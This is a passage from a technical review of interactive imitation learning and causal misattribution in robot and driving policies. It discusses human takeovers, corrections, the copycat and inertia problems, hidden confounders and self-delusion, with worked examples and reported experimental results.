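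| Simulated task | Cloning | HG-DAgger | RLIF, random takeovers | RLIF, takeovers after bad actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | 54 | 54 | 35 | 78 |
| Walker2d | 44 | 37 | 67 | 104 |
| Hopper | 65 | 49 | 91 | 109 |

A score of 100 matches a reference expert, and each score for the interactive methods is an average over three experts of different skill. With the weakest Walker2d expert, which scored about 20, RLIF reached 103 and HG-DAgger reached 12. Informative timing of takeovers clearly helped, but the score of 91 on Hopper with random takeovers must have come from something else in the data. The simulated supervisor followed RLIF's assumption exactly, and a person may not.

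With a person supervising a real arm, RLIF learned to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, and succeeded in every test after six rounds, or about 20 minutes. It learned to unfold a cloth with 95% success in seven rounds. These results show that the timing of a person's interventions can be informative enough for a robot to learn short tasks when the operator is attentive.

The human data in *Q-OIL* cast doubt on the general assumption. Measured against the best available action, the robot's actions were about equally good at the moments when people took over and when they didn't. What differed was the robot's recent progress. The researchers built a simulated supervisor that is likelier to take over when

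$$V^*(s_t)-V^*(s_{t-k})<\delta,$$

meaning that the expected reward $V^*$ has risen by less than $\delta$ in the last $k$ steps. Tests with this supervisor ranked six learning algorithms in the same order as tests with real people did. Penalizing the last action can then be misleading, since the robot may have lost its way much earlier.

A takeover may also mark a difficult part of the task. Mandlekar and colleagues observe that people tend to take over when a robot has trouble entering a bottleneck and return control once it gets through.

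Q-OIL uses human takeovers to guide exploration by giving the learner a bonus for the human's steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning would also credit this bonus to the robot's actions before the takeover, which would reward the robot for needing help. Q-OIL prevents this by estimating future rewards with a second critic trained without the bonus.

### Why silence is weak approval

EIL counts most uninterrupted steps as good enough, and RLIF gives them no penalty. How much approval that implies depends on how reliably the supervisor would have reacted to a mistake. If a fraction $b$ of short stretches of driving are bad and the supervisor takes over in a fraction $d$ of those, and never in good ones, then

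$$P(\text{bad}\mid\text{no takeover})=\frac{b(1-d)}{1-bd}.$$

Suppose 10% of stretches are bad. If the supervisor catches 95% of them, only 0.6% of the uninterrupted stretches are bad. If the supervisor catches half, 5.3% are bad. If the supervisor catches only 20%, 8.2% are bad, so the lack of an interruption is almost no evidence that a stretch was good.

One reason supervisors catch fewer mistakes is that they react slowly. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, saw this when people supervised simulated cars. Some didn't react in time, others noticed a mistake but waited to see whether the car would recover, and some took over too late to prevent a crash. In a separate test on a simulated humanoid, with a program as the expert and equal amounts of data, HG-DAgger's average reward was 4,165 with short delays and 3,343 with long ones.

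EIL, which treats the absence of a takeover as approval, crashed or left the road in every run on a simulated highway, compared with 85% of runs for HG-DAgger. This happened even though Zhu and colleagues counted a step as good only if it was more than 30 steps before a takeover. The problem was less severe elsewhere. At a roundabout, EIL failed in these ways in 30% of runs and HG-DAgger in 36%.

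Supervisors also differ in what they tolerate, so a run that a strict supervisor interrupts may still be better than one that a tolerant supervisor leaves alone. Zhu and colleagues therefore compare an interrupted run with an uninterrupted one only when the supervisor who interrupted is at least as tolerant as the other, in which case the interrupted run is probably worse. After a takeover, they ask the supervisor to rate the delay on a four-point scale, from a minor mistake to a crash, and learn a cost function from the resulting comparisons.

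A policy trained to imitate the expert and keep this cost low failed in 34% of highway runs. Part of the gain came from extra runs without a supervisor, in which crashes served as labels. Without them, the policy failed in 50% of runs, still well below HG-DAgger's rate. The car also drove slightly slower than HG-DAgger's.

Inconsistency within one supervisor causes similar problems. In a simulated racing game, Spencer and colleagues used an expert program that often gave very different scores to similar-looking states. EIL and HG-DAgger learned quickly at first, then stopped improving. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) describes interactive imitation learning as working well only when takeovers are consistent, and avoids it for that reason.

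If supervisors watch less closely as they come to trust the policy, the absence of a correction becomes less informative as the policy improves. Zhu and colleagues expect this and simulated it by raising the supervisor's tolerance during training, but they did not measure whether people's trust grew. RLIF would be especially vulnerable because it receives no penalty for mistakes that no supervisor notices.

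A learner can still learn from steps where the supervisor doesn't intervene if it models the supervisor. Korkmaz and Bıyık model takeovers as depending on what the person would have done and what the person expects of the robot. An uninterrupted step then counts as strong approval only where a bad action would probably have led to a takeover.

### Inferring when a correction applies again

Even a well-timed takeover does not show which feature of the scene mattered. Robohub describes what happens when a robot treats a person's push as only a disturbance. After the person lets go, the robot resumes its old path and continues spilling the drink. In *OOPSIERECOVER*, Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026) try to turn a few corrections into a rule that a frozen VLA can follow in new scenes.

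In OopsieRecover, the human takes over as usual but also describes the problem in words and names the type of correction, so the reason doesn't have to be inferred from motion alone. If the person says "wrong object" after moving the gripper away from the spoon, three of the four explanations for the mug correction become unlikely.

A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, then identifies the relevant objects and writes a small program that computes a cost from their positions $P$:

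$$C(P)=\chi(P)\,\big[D(P)+\lambda R(P)\big].$$

The condition $\chi$ is 1 when the correction applies and 0 otherwise. $D$ measures how badly the scene violates the correction, and $R$ discourages actions that neglect the task. If a mug has hit a coffee machine, for example, $\chi$ might be 1 near the machine and $D$ might penalize too little clearance. The rule no longer depends on the exact path the human took.

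Several programs could explain the same correction, so OopsieRecover tests each proposal against the recordings, and the model revises any that fail. The average of $\chi D$ must be higher just before the takeover than during it, and higher than after the human returns control, if the episode continues. The score must also exceed a trigger threshold at some point before the takeover. This threshold is the lowest score in the same pre-takeover recordings while $\chi$ is on, so the threshold test mainly catches conditions that never switch on. A harmless step in those recordings could also set the threshold too low and make the rule trigger too easily.

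When the score passes the threshold in a new scene, the VLA proposes several action chunks. A model of the scene's motion predicts where each would move the objects, and the robot executes the chunk with the lowest predicted cost.

Bahety and colleagues tested this on three simulated kitchen tasks with five to eight corrections each. Fine-tuning the VLA on the same human-controlled steps helped when the scene started exactly as it had during the correction, but not when objects or rooms changed. OopsieRecover did significantly better than every comparison method in both of those cases. On the coffee-mug task, it succeeded in 84% of 25 test scenes after eight corrections, while fine-tuning reached 28% with at least as many corrections.

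On a real arm, with three to six corrections per task, OopsieRecover completed an average of 61.0% of task stages, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method. But when objects started in new positions in a familiar scene, its lead over the unmodified VLA was not statistically significant. The simulated tests used the simulator's physics to predict the effect of each action, an advantage that a real robot doesn't have.

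These comparisons favour explaining a correction over copying it, but they don't isolate what the takeover itself contributed. Fine-tuning used the human's motion without the explanation, and no comparison tested the reverse.

In a further test, OopsieRecover had to recognize when a correction should apply again. After a single correction about hitting a coffee machine's steam handle, it detected and prevented the same collision in all ten new scenes. An operator steered the robot towards the handle in every trial, so the test measured missed detections but not false alarms. The rule OopsieRecover learns from a correction can depend only on visible positions, so it could learn to keep a mug upright near the machine, but not to slow down only when the mug is full.

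## Causal misattribution in cloned policies

A cloned policy can fail because it lacks information that the expert uses, such as whether a mug is full, or because it uses information that the expert doesn't. De Haan and colleagues define *causal misattribution* as the failure that results when a cloned policy misidentifies the causes of the expert's actions.

The main example in "Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" is a thought experiment about two identical networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. Network A receives an image of the windscreen and the dashboard, and network B receives the same image with the dashboard blacked out. Both fit the recordings well, but only B drives well on the road. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes, and A has learned to brake only when that light is on. Because the light is an effect of braking, it stays off until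 the car brakes, so A never starts to brake for a pedestrian.

Network A does worse even though it receives more information. De Haan and colleagues treat this as the telltale symptom of causal misattribution.

### Why held-out error looks fine

As with the gripper lamp, the cue and the expert's action also agree in held-out recordings. If the expert starts or stops braking 100 times in 10,000 steps, the rule "brake when the light is on" is 99% accurate. The rule is wrong at all 100 changes, which an engineer would see by scoring those steps alone but not from the usual average over all steps.

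In de Haan and colleagues' causal model, the previous state and action, written $Z^t=[X^{t-1},A^{t-1}]$, influence everything in the current state $X^t$. If the expert was braking for a pedestrian a moment ago, the pedestrian is probably still there and the brake light is on. Only the pedestrian affects the expert's next action $A^t$, but the light correlates with that action because $Z^t$ influences both. When the learner drives, the light depends only on what the learner just did, while the pedestrian is still a reason to brake.

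### Past actions as a nuisance cue

The brake light is a good predictor because it reveals the driver's previous action. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) argue in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* that the previous action is the nuisance cue in many reported cases of causal misattribution. They call this the *copycat problem*.

One example is a car that waits at a red light and drives off when the light turns green. If 0 means brake and 1 means throttle, the expert's actions are 0, 0, …, 0, 1, 1, …, 1. A policy that always repeats the expert's previous action is wrong only once, when the expert switches from brake to throttle. But when the policy controls the car, it repeats its own previous action, which is always to brake, so the car never moves.

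Wen and colleagues expect the problem when the expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the learner can easily recover past actions from its input. Robot arms often meet both conditions. At ten commands a second, each command is usually much like the previous one, and the learner can roughly infer the previous command from two successive joint readings.

Deleting this information isn't always possible. Spencer and colleagues point out that a policy often needs its past actions to move smoothly.

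### The same network with and without the previous action

To test for the problem, de Haan and colleagues trained pairs of identical networks on the same demonstrations and gave only one network in each pair the expert's previous action. They used the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown, the one-legged Hopper, and MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley. In MountainCar and Hopper, they added the previous action to the numeric input and gave the comparison network random noise instead. In the Atari games, they showed the previous action as a small digit on the screen.

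Policies without this cue approached the expert's reward as the number of demonstrations grew. Policies with the cue needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. Both kinds of policy had near-zero error on held-out demonstrations. On Pong, the policy with the cue had lower held-out error than the one without it but earned less reward.

Statistical tests on the recordings don't easily separate the nuisance cue from the causes either. On MountainCar, the cue (the previous action) shared 0.654 bits of information with the expert's next action. The two true causes shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits, so the cue was a better predictor than one of them. A standard causal-discovery test measures how much of this information remains once $Z^t$ is known. Almost none remained for any of the three, because the simulator computes each state exactly from the one before. The test would thus wrongly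 indicate that the expert's action has no cause in the current state. De Haan and colleagues therefore argue that finding the causes requires causal interventions.

The researchers deliberately added the cue used in these tests. For a more natural case, they reproduce results that Wang and colleagues published in 2019 on driving in the video game GTA V, where one policy received the car's recent path and the other didn't. The policy with history had better perplexity on held-out demonstrations (0.834 compared with 0.989, where lower is better). But it drove a distance of only 144.92, compared with 268.95 without history (the reproduced table gives no unit). It also had nearly twice as many collisions on average, though the counts varied widely.

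### The objection that nothing is confounded

In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer and colleagues accept that such failures happen but reject the causal explanation. By the standard definition, the state $s_t$ and the action $a_t$ are confounded only if

$$P(a_t\mid do(s_t))\neq P(a_t\mid s_t),$$

that is, if the expert would act differently when something else had put the car in the same state. De Haan and colleagues call $Z^t$ a confounder, but $Z^t$ consists of the previous state and action, and both are in the recordings. Spencer and colleagues found no hidden variable in any of these tests. If the demonstrations were unlimited and covered every state, and the policy class included the expert's policy, cloning would learn the right action whether the brake light was on or off.

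On this view, the failure is covariate shift caused by too little data or too limited a policy class. Either limitation forces the learner to make some errors, mostly at the few steps where the cue and the expert disagree. When the learner drives, it treats one wrong decision to brake as evidence for braking at the next step, which leads it to repeat the error.

A limited network can learn to follow the wrong cue even with unlimited data. Suppose the expert starts or stops braking once in 100 steps, and the network correctly detects from a single image whether a pedestrian is in the way 95% of the time. Following the light is wrong on 1% of the expert's steps, and following the pedestrian is wrong on 5%. When the two cues disagree, the light is right about 84% of the time, so the most accurate policy always follows the light. More recordings wouldn't change this, but a network that recognized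 pedestrians with more than 99% accuracy would be more accurate if it followed the pedestrian.

Spencer and colleagues also report that when they repeated experiments in which cloning had done badly, including those of de Haan and colleagues, stronger optimization and different networks gave reasonable results. In their own comparison, they trained policies on 25 expert runs with and without the previous action. Four of the seven tasks show the range of results:

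| Task | Expert's reward | Cloning without previous action | Cloning with previous action |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | −99.6 | −107.8 | −105.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,515 | 4,388 | 4,338 |
| Ant | 4,186 | 3,353 | 2,919 |
| Walker2d | 5,496 | 5,349 | 4,451 |

The extra cue did no harm on MountainCar, where de Haan and colleagues had seen a clear loss. This is good evidence that the loss isn't inevitable. But on Walker2d, average reward fell by 17% and varied more than twice as much, so the cue may not be harmless. The comparison left out Hopper and the Atari games, so MountainCar is the only task it shares with the earlier tests.

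Much of the disagreement is about what "confounded" applies to. De Haan and colleagues consider individual features, and the brake light does correlate with braking without causing it. Spencer and colleagues consider the whole state, and an expert who can see both the light and the pedestrian acts the same way however that state came about. Both claims are true. De Haan and colleagues also prove, under mild assumptions, that a learner must have found the right causes if it correctly predicts the expert's response to every state set by intervention. When nothing is hidden, a learner that copied the expert perfectly on every possible state would meet this condition.

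Real demonstrations don't come close to covering every state, so "causal misattribution" remains a useful name for what the policy has learned. Spencer and colleagues better explain why it learned that. Their explanation also implies that collecting different data or using a better network can sometimes fix the problem without a search for causes.

### Hidden confounders

Both sides agree about cases where the expert acts on something the learner can't observe. Spencer and colleagues concede that such a hidden confounder would cause poor performance even with unlimited data. The network that misses 5% of pedestrians already partly has this problem. In the recordings, the brake light is real evidence of a pedestrian because it reflects what a driver who sees better than the network has just noticed, but that evidence disappears when the learner drives.

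Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues (2021), in *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, analyze how severe this problem can become. In their setting, a *context* stays fixed throughout each run. The expert saw the context and the learner can see it when acting, but the recordings omit it. The learner can also practise in the real environment but receives no reward.

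Suppose the expert carried some mugs slowly and others quickly, depending on whether they were full, but nobody recorded which were full. The new robot has a scale and can detect which mugs are full. If 70% of the recorded runs are slow, 70% of the mugs may have been full and carried slowly, or 70% may have been empty and carried slowly. The recordings fit both explanations equally well. If the expert actually carried full mugs slowly and the robot learns the opposite rule, it will rush every full mug.

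Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that such pairs of policies exist whenever the context does not affect how the world responds to actions, there are at least as many contexts as actions, and the mix of contexts in the recordings is unknown. One policy in the pair can be the best possible and the other the worst, and no amount of expert data can distinguish them. In the mug example, knowing that 70% of the recorded mugs were full would resolve the ambiguity. A visible effect of the weight, such as an arm that sags under a full mug, might also resolve it.

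They also prove that if the context doesn't affect the reward, and every context the robot will meet also occurred in the recordings, then any deterministic policy that reproduces the expert's overall frequencies of states and actions is optimal. For example, if a robot only has to get the mug to the shelf and isn't penalized for spilling, confusing full mugs with empty ones doesn't reduce its reward.

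### Policies that repeat themselves

Wen and colleagues tested whether cloned policies copy their past actions. They cloned policies for six simulated control tasks, using two successive observations of joint positions as input, and then trained a small network to predict each action from the nine before it. If a policy copies its past actions, its actions should be easier to predict than the expert's. They were easier to predict on all six tasks, and on Hopper the prediction error was about an eighth as large. One Walker2d policy fell because its right knee stayed straight when it should have bent, and some HalfCheetah policies never started to move.

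Across the tasks, the more predictable a learner was relative to its expert, the smaller the share of the expert's reward it earned. With only six tasks, this correlation is weak evidence that copying caused the loss, since a hard task could make a learner both more predictable and less successful.

A further experiment by Wen and colleagues is more convincing. They trained a second network to guess the previous action from the policy's internal features, and trained the policy to make that guess fail. The second network also saw the next action, so the policy gained nothing by discarding information it needed to choose correctly. On Hopper, reward rose from 293 to 683 even though error on held-out demonstrations rose from 0.0009 to 0.0095, so choosing by held-out error would have meant keeping the worse policy.

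Some of the results support Spencer and colleagues instead. Limiting how much information could pass from the input to the action, without targeting the previous action, raised the reward on Walker2d from 592 to 962 and worked as well as the full method on HalfCheetah. A better choice of network therefore solved part of the problem. Wen and colleagues add that their improvement on tasks with camera images was not yet significant.

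An engineer can't rule out copying just because adding history improved the policy. On five of the six tasks, plain cloning did better with two observations than with one, because a single set of joint positions doesn't show how fast the joints are moving. On Walker2d, reward rose from 363 to 592.

### Cars that stay stopped

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found a related fault that nobody had introduced deliberately. Their policy drove in the CARLA simulator using a camera image, its own speed and a route command such as "turn right". In the recordings, a stationary car is almost always still stationary a moment later. The policy therefore learned to associate low speed with not accelerating, and after a stop it often failed to start again. They call this the *inertia problem*.

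They counted a failed episode as a case of inertia if the car had stood still, with no throttle applied, for at least the last eight seconds before time ran out. The share of such episodes grew as the training data increased from 2 to 100 hours, even though the expert had driven with noise added to its controls. In most conditions the policy drove best when trained on only 10 hours. These results show that "collect more data" is poor advice when the new recordings resemble the old ones. They don't refute Spencer and colleagues, whose argument requires the data to cover all states, because 100 hours in one small simulated town mostly repeat the same few situations.

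The policy needs the car's speed as an input, because a single image doesn't show how fast the car is going. Codevilla and colleagues kept this input but also trained the network to predict the speed from the image, so that it would learn visual signs of when a car should move. In a new town with new weather, this raised success from 66% to 90% on empty roads and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, though some cars still got stuck.

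Two policies trained on the same data with different random seeds also failed differently. One collided more often, while the other tended to stop even when there was no hazard. This suggests that several rules fit the recordings about equally well, and that which one a network learns depends partly on chance. A hidden confounder may also have contributed, since the expert was a program that knew the exact positions of all vehicles and pedestrians.

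*Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) reports that inertia is worst in models that receive the car's speed or earlier commands. Every extra input multiplies the number of combinations of values the training data would have to cover.

### Robot policies with memory

A robot sometimes needs to remember what happened earlier, such as when its own arm blocks the camera's view of the mug. Yet *BPP* (2026) notes that most high-performing robot policies use only the current observation, because adding past ones often makes them worse. It also notes that policies can learn shortcuts other than copying past actions, since a long sequence of images contains many other irrelevant patterns. *Workspace Models* (2026) states that robot datasets are usually too small for a network to learn which parts of a long history matter.

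Modern policies don't all fail by copying. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (Torne, Tang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the predictability test on three robomimic tasks. Policies that predict a single action by regression were again more predictable than the demonstrators. Diffusion policies had the opposite fault, with actions that depended far less on the previous action than the demonstrators' did. Yet diffusion policies clearly did worse when given 16 steps of history, while the regression policies showed no such drop. Copying therefore can't explain why history hurt the diffusion policies.

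Torne and colleagues also used the opposite remedy to Wen and colleagues. They trained the policy to output its past actions along with its future ones, which forced it to keep information about the past actions. Across six simulated tasks, average success rose by more than 60% compared with diffusion policies that had the same history but not this training.

The two results are compatible because past actions are more informative in one set of tasks than in the other. Many of the robomimic demonstrations came from several people who each did the task differently, so the last few actions show which approach is being followed. Some of the new tasks also required the robot to remember how many times it had already placed an object. For a walking robot with one correct next action, the previous action adds much less information. An engineer therefore needs to know the task before treating past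 actions as a nuisance cue.

### Shortcuts in vision-language-action models

Large pre-trained models still have this problem. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) describes VLAs that carry out the task they associate with the camera view, regardless of the instruction. Suppose all recordings of the mug task come from a camera on the left, and all recordings of putting away a spoon come from one on the right. A policy can then choose the task from the view alone. If someone moves the camera to the right and asks for the mug, such a policy will make the robot put away the spoon.

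An ordinary rollout soon exposes a policy's reliance on the brake light, because the learner's own actions turn the light on and off. Those actions don't move a fixed camera, so a rollout with the usual camera and instruction succeeds, and this shortcut stays hidden until someone changes which camera is paired with which instruction.

More recordings with the same pairing would not help, since none of them would show the mug task from the right. Engineers can vary the cameras, but diverse robot demonstrations are expensive, so *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) looks for remedies in training. It finds that VLAs differ substantially in how easily they learn visual shortcuts, depending on the pre-trained vision-language model inside them. The shortcut enters the early layers in all of them, but they differ in how far the later layers use the instruction to correct it.

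The data alone therefore don't determine whether a VLA learns a shortcut, which again fits the view that the policy class matters. *When Listening Becomes Easier* also proposes *task scrubbing*, a training method that makes the policy less likely to rely on visual shortcuts. In simulation and on real robots, it made several VLAs more robust to unfamiliar conditions and often eliminated the shortcut. The *action margin*, a measurement of the network's internal features, correlated with how the models behaved. Engineers could use it to compare models without rollouts.

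## How far corrections remove causal misattribution

A policy that relies on the brake light fails only once it drives, so the obvious remedy is to let it drive, ask the expert what it should have done, and retrain. Wen and colleagues list DAgger among the methods that resolve causal misattribution by querying an expert. The argument that this works has three premises:

1. The learner's mistakes produce states in which the cue and the cause disagree, such as a lit brake light on an empty road.
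2. The expert labels these states according to the cause.
3. With enough such labels, following the cue leads to more training errors than following the cause, so training favours the cause.

All three are plausible for a simulated car with a program as its expert, but each can fail with a physical robot and a human expert.

### Cues that the learner's mistakes leave alone

Many cues, like the position of a fixed camera, don't depend on the robot's actions, unlike the brake light, which the learner's own driving switches on and off. *CIVIL* (2025) describes a robot that learns to pick up a cup from demonstrations in which a bowl always stands in the same position relative to it. The robot may learn to infer the cup's position from the bowl's. A clumsy grasp at the cup usually leaves the bowl where it was, so labels on the learner's states can't separate the two objects unless somebody moves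 the bowl.

On-policy data can also contain misleading correlations. In an experiment in *CUPID* (2025), a real robot had to pull a book off a shelf, horizontally if nothing lay on top of it and vertically if another book did. In the demonstrations, a white background was correlated with horizontal pulls. The tests always used the white background, and the policy succeeded only 44% of the time, often pulling horizontally and making the upper book fall.

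An expert who labelled these failures with "pull vertically" would have provided exactly the examples needed to show that the background does not determine the correct action. Knowing only which runs failed is less useful. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports that Demo-SCORE, a method that trains a classifier to tell failed states from successful ones, attributed the failures to the stacked book. The background was white in successes and failures alike, so it could not help the classifier tell them apart. *CUPID*'s method instead traced the failures to the demonstrations that caused them, and rebalancing the dataset accordingly raised success to 84%.

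### Whether the expert labels by the cause

A program that reads the pedestrian's position from the simulator always bases its labels on the cause, but people do so less reliably. If labelling without controlling the car changes how people act, as Kelly and colleagues warn, their labels don't reliably show what they respond to when driving. Gao and colleagues conclude in their survey that adding corrections to the dataset helps only when they are accurate and cover the relevant failures.

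The expert may also have a good reason to use the supposed nuisance cue, such as to keep movement smooth, which Spencer and colleagues mention. A driver who has started to brake may keep braking briefly after the road clears to avoid a jerk. The previous action is then a real cause of the next one, and a policy that ignored it completely would be wrong too.

### Counting the frames

The labels change what the policy learns only if enough of them contradict the cue. Suppose a network can follow only one of two rules, "brake when the light is on" or "brake when there is a pedestrian". In 1,000 logged frames, the light rule is wrong on the 20 frames where the expert starts or stops braking. The pedestrian rule is wrong on 50, because the network misjudges 5% of images, so training favours the light rule.

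The learner then brakes for 40 frames on an empty road, and the expert labels every frame "don't brake". The light is on throughout, so the light rule is wrong on all 40 frames, while the pedestrian rule is wrong on about 2. The light rule now has 60 errors in total and the pedestrian rule has 52, so training favours the pedestrian rule. Thirty-two such frames would have been enough.

With a human gate, the same mistake produces different data because the human takes over and releases the brake. In the first recorded frame, the light is still on from the learner's braking, so the light rule is wrong. From the next frame on, the light is off and the human isn't braking, so the rule matches the human's action again. A takeover of any length adds one error to the light rule's total and 0.05 errors per frame to the pedestrian rule's.

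| Training data in the invented example | Errors of the light rule | Errors of the pedestrian rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 logged frames | 20 | 50 |
| The log and one fully labelled 40-frame stretch | 60 | 52 |
| The log and one 20-frame takeover | 21 | 51 |
| The log and a hundred 20-frame takeovers | 120 | 150 |
| The log and a hundred 10-frame takeovers | 120 | 100 |

Takeovers of 20 frames or more never reverse the ranking of the two rules, because each adds at least as many errors to the pedestrian rule as to the light rule. Giving all takeover frames more weight doesn't help, since it multiplies the added errors for both rules by the same factor. Giving extra weight to only the first moments of a takeover, as Xu and colleagues did, would help.

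Another solution is to use the frames before the takeover, as EIL does. If the last 15 frames of the learner's mistaken braking are labeled as errors, each takeover adds 16 errors to the light rule. Three 20-frame takeovers then bring the totals to 68 and about 55.

Inaccurate labels delay the reversal but needn't prevent it. If the expert labels every frame but gets one in five wrong at random, the 40-frame stretch gives totals of 52 and about 59, so the light rule still wins. A stretch of 53 frames would reverse the order. Long takeovers don't reverse it in this example, even when the expert makes no mistakes.

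No published experiment seems to test this difference directly. A good test would add a known nuisance cue and give both methods the same number of labelled frames. The driving study by Kelly and colleagues compared the two methods but did not add one. The example is also simpler than real training, where a network can combine both cues, and a human who brakes again during a takeover creates more frames in which the light and the action differ.

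### Asking the expert only where it matters

Many of DAgger's labels fall on states where both rules give the same answer. De Haan and colleagues propose to spend the labels on deciding which features are causes. If the observation consists of $n$ separate features, each one either influences the expert or doesn't, so there are $2^n$ possible causal graphs. Their method works as follows:

1. Write a graph as a list $G$ of $n$ ones and zeros, with a one for each supposed cause.
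2. Train a single network on the demonstrations with randomly chosen graphs. It receives the list and the features $X$, with the supposed nuisance features set to zero: $\pi_G(X)=f_\phi([X\odot G,\,G])$. Afterwards, changing $G$ turns the network into a different policy.
3. Run a mixture of these policies and collect the states they visit.
4. Ask the expert to label only the states where the policies disagree most.
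5. Keep the graph whose policy best predicts the expert's labels.

MountainCar with the previous action added has three features, so there are eight graphs. Pong, which de Haan and colleagues compress to 30 features, has over a billion. They therefore fit one weight per feature, which measures how much including that feature helps, instead of scoring each graph separately.

On MountainCar and Hopper, this method found the true causes with a small number of queries and earned more reward than DAgger with the same number. DAgger needed hundreds of queries to reach a similar reward on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper. So DAgger can overcome a nuisance cue given enough labels, which is the third premise, but it may need more labels than any person would provide. These DAgger runs all included the cue, so they don't show how many of the labels were needed just to correct ordinary compounding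 error. The new method closed only part of the gap between policies trained with and without the cue.

Querying the expert didn't work on the three Atari games. De Haan and colleagues think this is because agreement with the expert is an imperfect proxy for reward. A policy can match the expert on nearly all the queried frames and still miss the ball. Choosing the graph by the total reward of whole runs, with no expert involved, worked better. On Pong and UpNDown, the resulting policies performed as well as those trained on the same compressed images without the cue. On MountainCar and Hopper, choosing by reward took tens of runs and gave better final results than expert queries.

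GAIL, which trains a policy until its runs resemble the expert's, also needs no new labels. Its learning curves with and without the cue did not differ significantly, although it needed about 1,500 runs on Hopper. This suggests that a learner can stop relying on a cue through practice, without new expert labels, if it has another signal of which behavior is better, such as a reward or a comparison with the demonstrations.

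The search over graphs requires features that separate causes from nuisance cues. When de Haan and colleagues mixed MountainCar's three input numbers so that each new number combined all three, the reward after 20 expert queries fell from −140 to −165. Robot cameras make this harder. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) adds a graph search to ACT, a widely used robot policy, and reports better generalization than plain ACT. But its image encoder produces 153,600 numbers, too many to try every subset.

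### When the learner mistakes its own actions for the expert's

In all these tests, the learner could observe the true causes. When the expert acts on information hidden from the learner, a policy that remembers its past actions can develop another fault, which Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call *self-delusion* in *Shaking the foundations*. In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box, so a model trained on the recordings learns that the opened box contains the prize. When the model has to choose, it picks a box at random and then predicts the prize with certainty. The correct probability is one half, because a random choice gives no information about where the prize is.

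Let $\theta$ be the hidden variable, $a$ the action and $o$ what the learner observes afterwards. The wrong and the right way to update are

$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)\quad\text{and}\quad P(\theta\mid do(a),o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a).$$

The factor $P(a\mid\theta)$ belongs in the calculation only if someone who knew $\theta$ chose the action. A learner's own action is a causal intervention, so the learner should infer $\theta$ only from the action's effects.

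The extra factor can outweigh a lot of contrary evidence. In another example by Ortega and colleagues, one of five slot-machine arms pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. A learner that treats its own pull as the expert's multiplies the odds that the pulled arm is the best one by 6. A payout multiplies those odds by 3 and a failure by 1/3. In four typical pulls of a wrong arm, three fail and one pays, so the odds rise by a factor of $6^4\times(1/3)^3\times3=144$ when they should fall to a ninth of their starting value.

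Ortega and colleagues show three sample runs of a deluded learner and three of a learner that treats its actions as causal interventions, with 20 pulls per run. In one run, the deluded learner pulled the same wrong arm 19 times. The learner that treated its actions as interventions ended up favouring the best arm in all three of its runs.

*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats self-delusion and the brake-light problem as the same kind of fault, because a hidden variable that affects both states and actions can represent either. But they differ for data collection. In the brake-light problem, the learner can see the pedestrian, so a better network or broader demonstrations can help. In self-delusion, the variable is hidden from the learner, and Ortega and colleagues argue that using a more flexible network or more demonstrations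 does not remove the bias.

The solution proposed by Ortega and colleagues closely resembles DAgger with a policy that has memory. The learner acts, and an expert who knows the hidden variable gives the action it should have taken. Training then raises the probability of the expert's action given the learner's own history. Because the learner chose its past actions without knowing the hidden variable, training on the expert's labels teaches the policy not to treat those actions as evidence about it. Ortega and colleagues described learning this from recorded demonstrations alone as an open problem.

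Takeovers may provide less of this training. A few steps after the human takes control, the recent history consists of the human's actions, which do reflect the hidden variable. A policy trained on those steps can again learn to continue whatever it has just done.

### When labels make up for missing information

In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) study when on-policy training lets a learner eventually match an expert who knows a context hidden from the learner. They assume that the context stays fixed during a run. For the learner to match the expert, its observations must gradually reveal the context, and its early mistakes must be recoverable.

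Under these conditions, the average loss per step over a very long run is at most $H\,\epsilon_{\text{on}}(\infty)$. $H$ limits the cost of recovering from one mistake, much like the recovery cost $u$, and $\epsilon_{\text{on}}(\infty)$ is the error that remains late in the run, after the learner has had time to work out the context. If that error goes to zero, so does the average loss. The corresponding bound for cloning adds up the errors over the whole run, including the early ones, and Swamy and colleagues prove that the loss is about that large on some problems.

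The experiment used a five-armed slot machine with noisy feedback and learners that computed the probabilities exactly, so poor network training can't explain the results. The on-policy learner matched the expert wherever the feedback contained any information. The cloning learner matched the expert in some settings and failed in others, with sharp boundaries between them. In a setting where it failed, it kept repeating its first, random choice and was right only a fifth of the time, even after 2,000 pulls.

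Cloning worked in a wider range of settings when the expert made more mistakes. Swamy and colleagues explain that the expert's runs then overlap more with the learner's. The odds calculation leads to the same result. A pull by an inconsistent expert is weaker evidence about the best arm, so a learner that misreads its own pulls is misled less.

They also trained networks on two simulated running tasks in which the expert always knew the target speed but the learner did not. On HalfCheetah, the learner could observe whether it was running too fast or too slow. On Ant, it learned the target only at step 200. Giving cloned policies the last five steps of history made them worse on both tasks. DAgger policies with history showed no sharp drop, and by the end of a run they predicted the expert's actions better than DAgger policies without it. These averages come from only four training runs, and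 the expert was a program, but the results fit the theory well.

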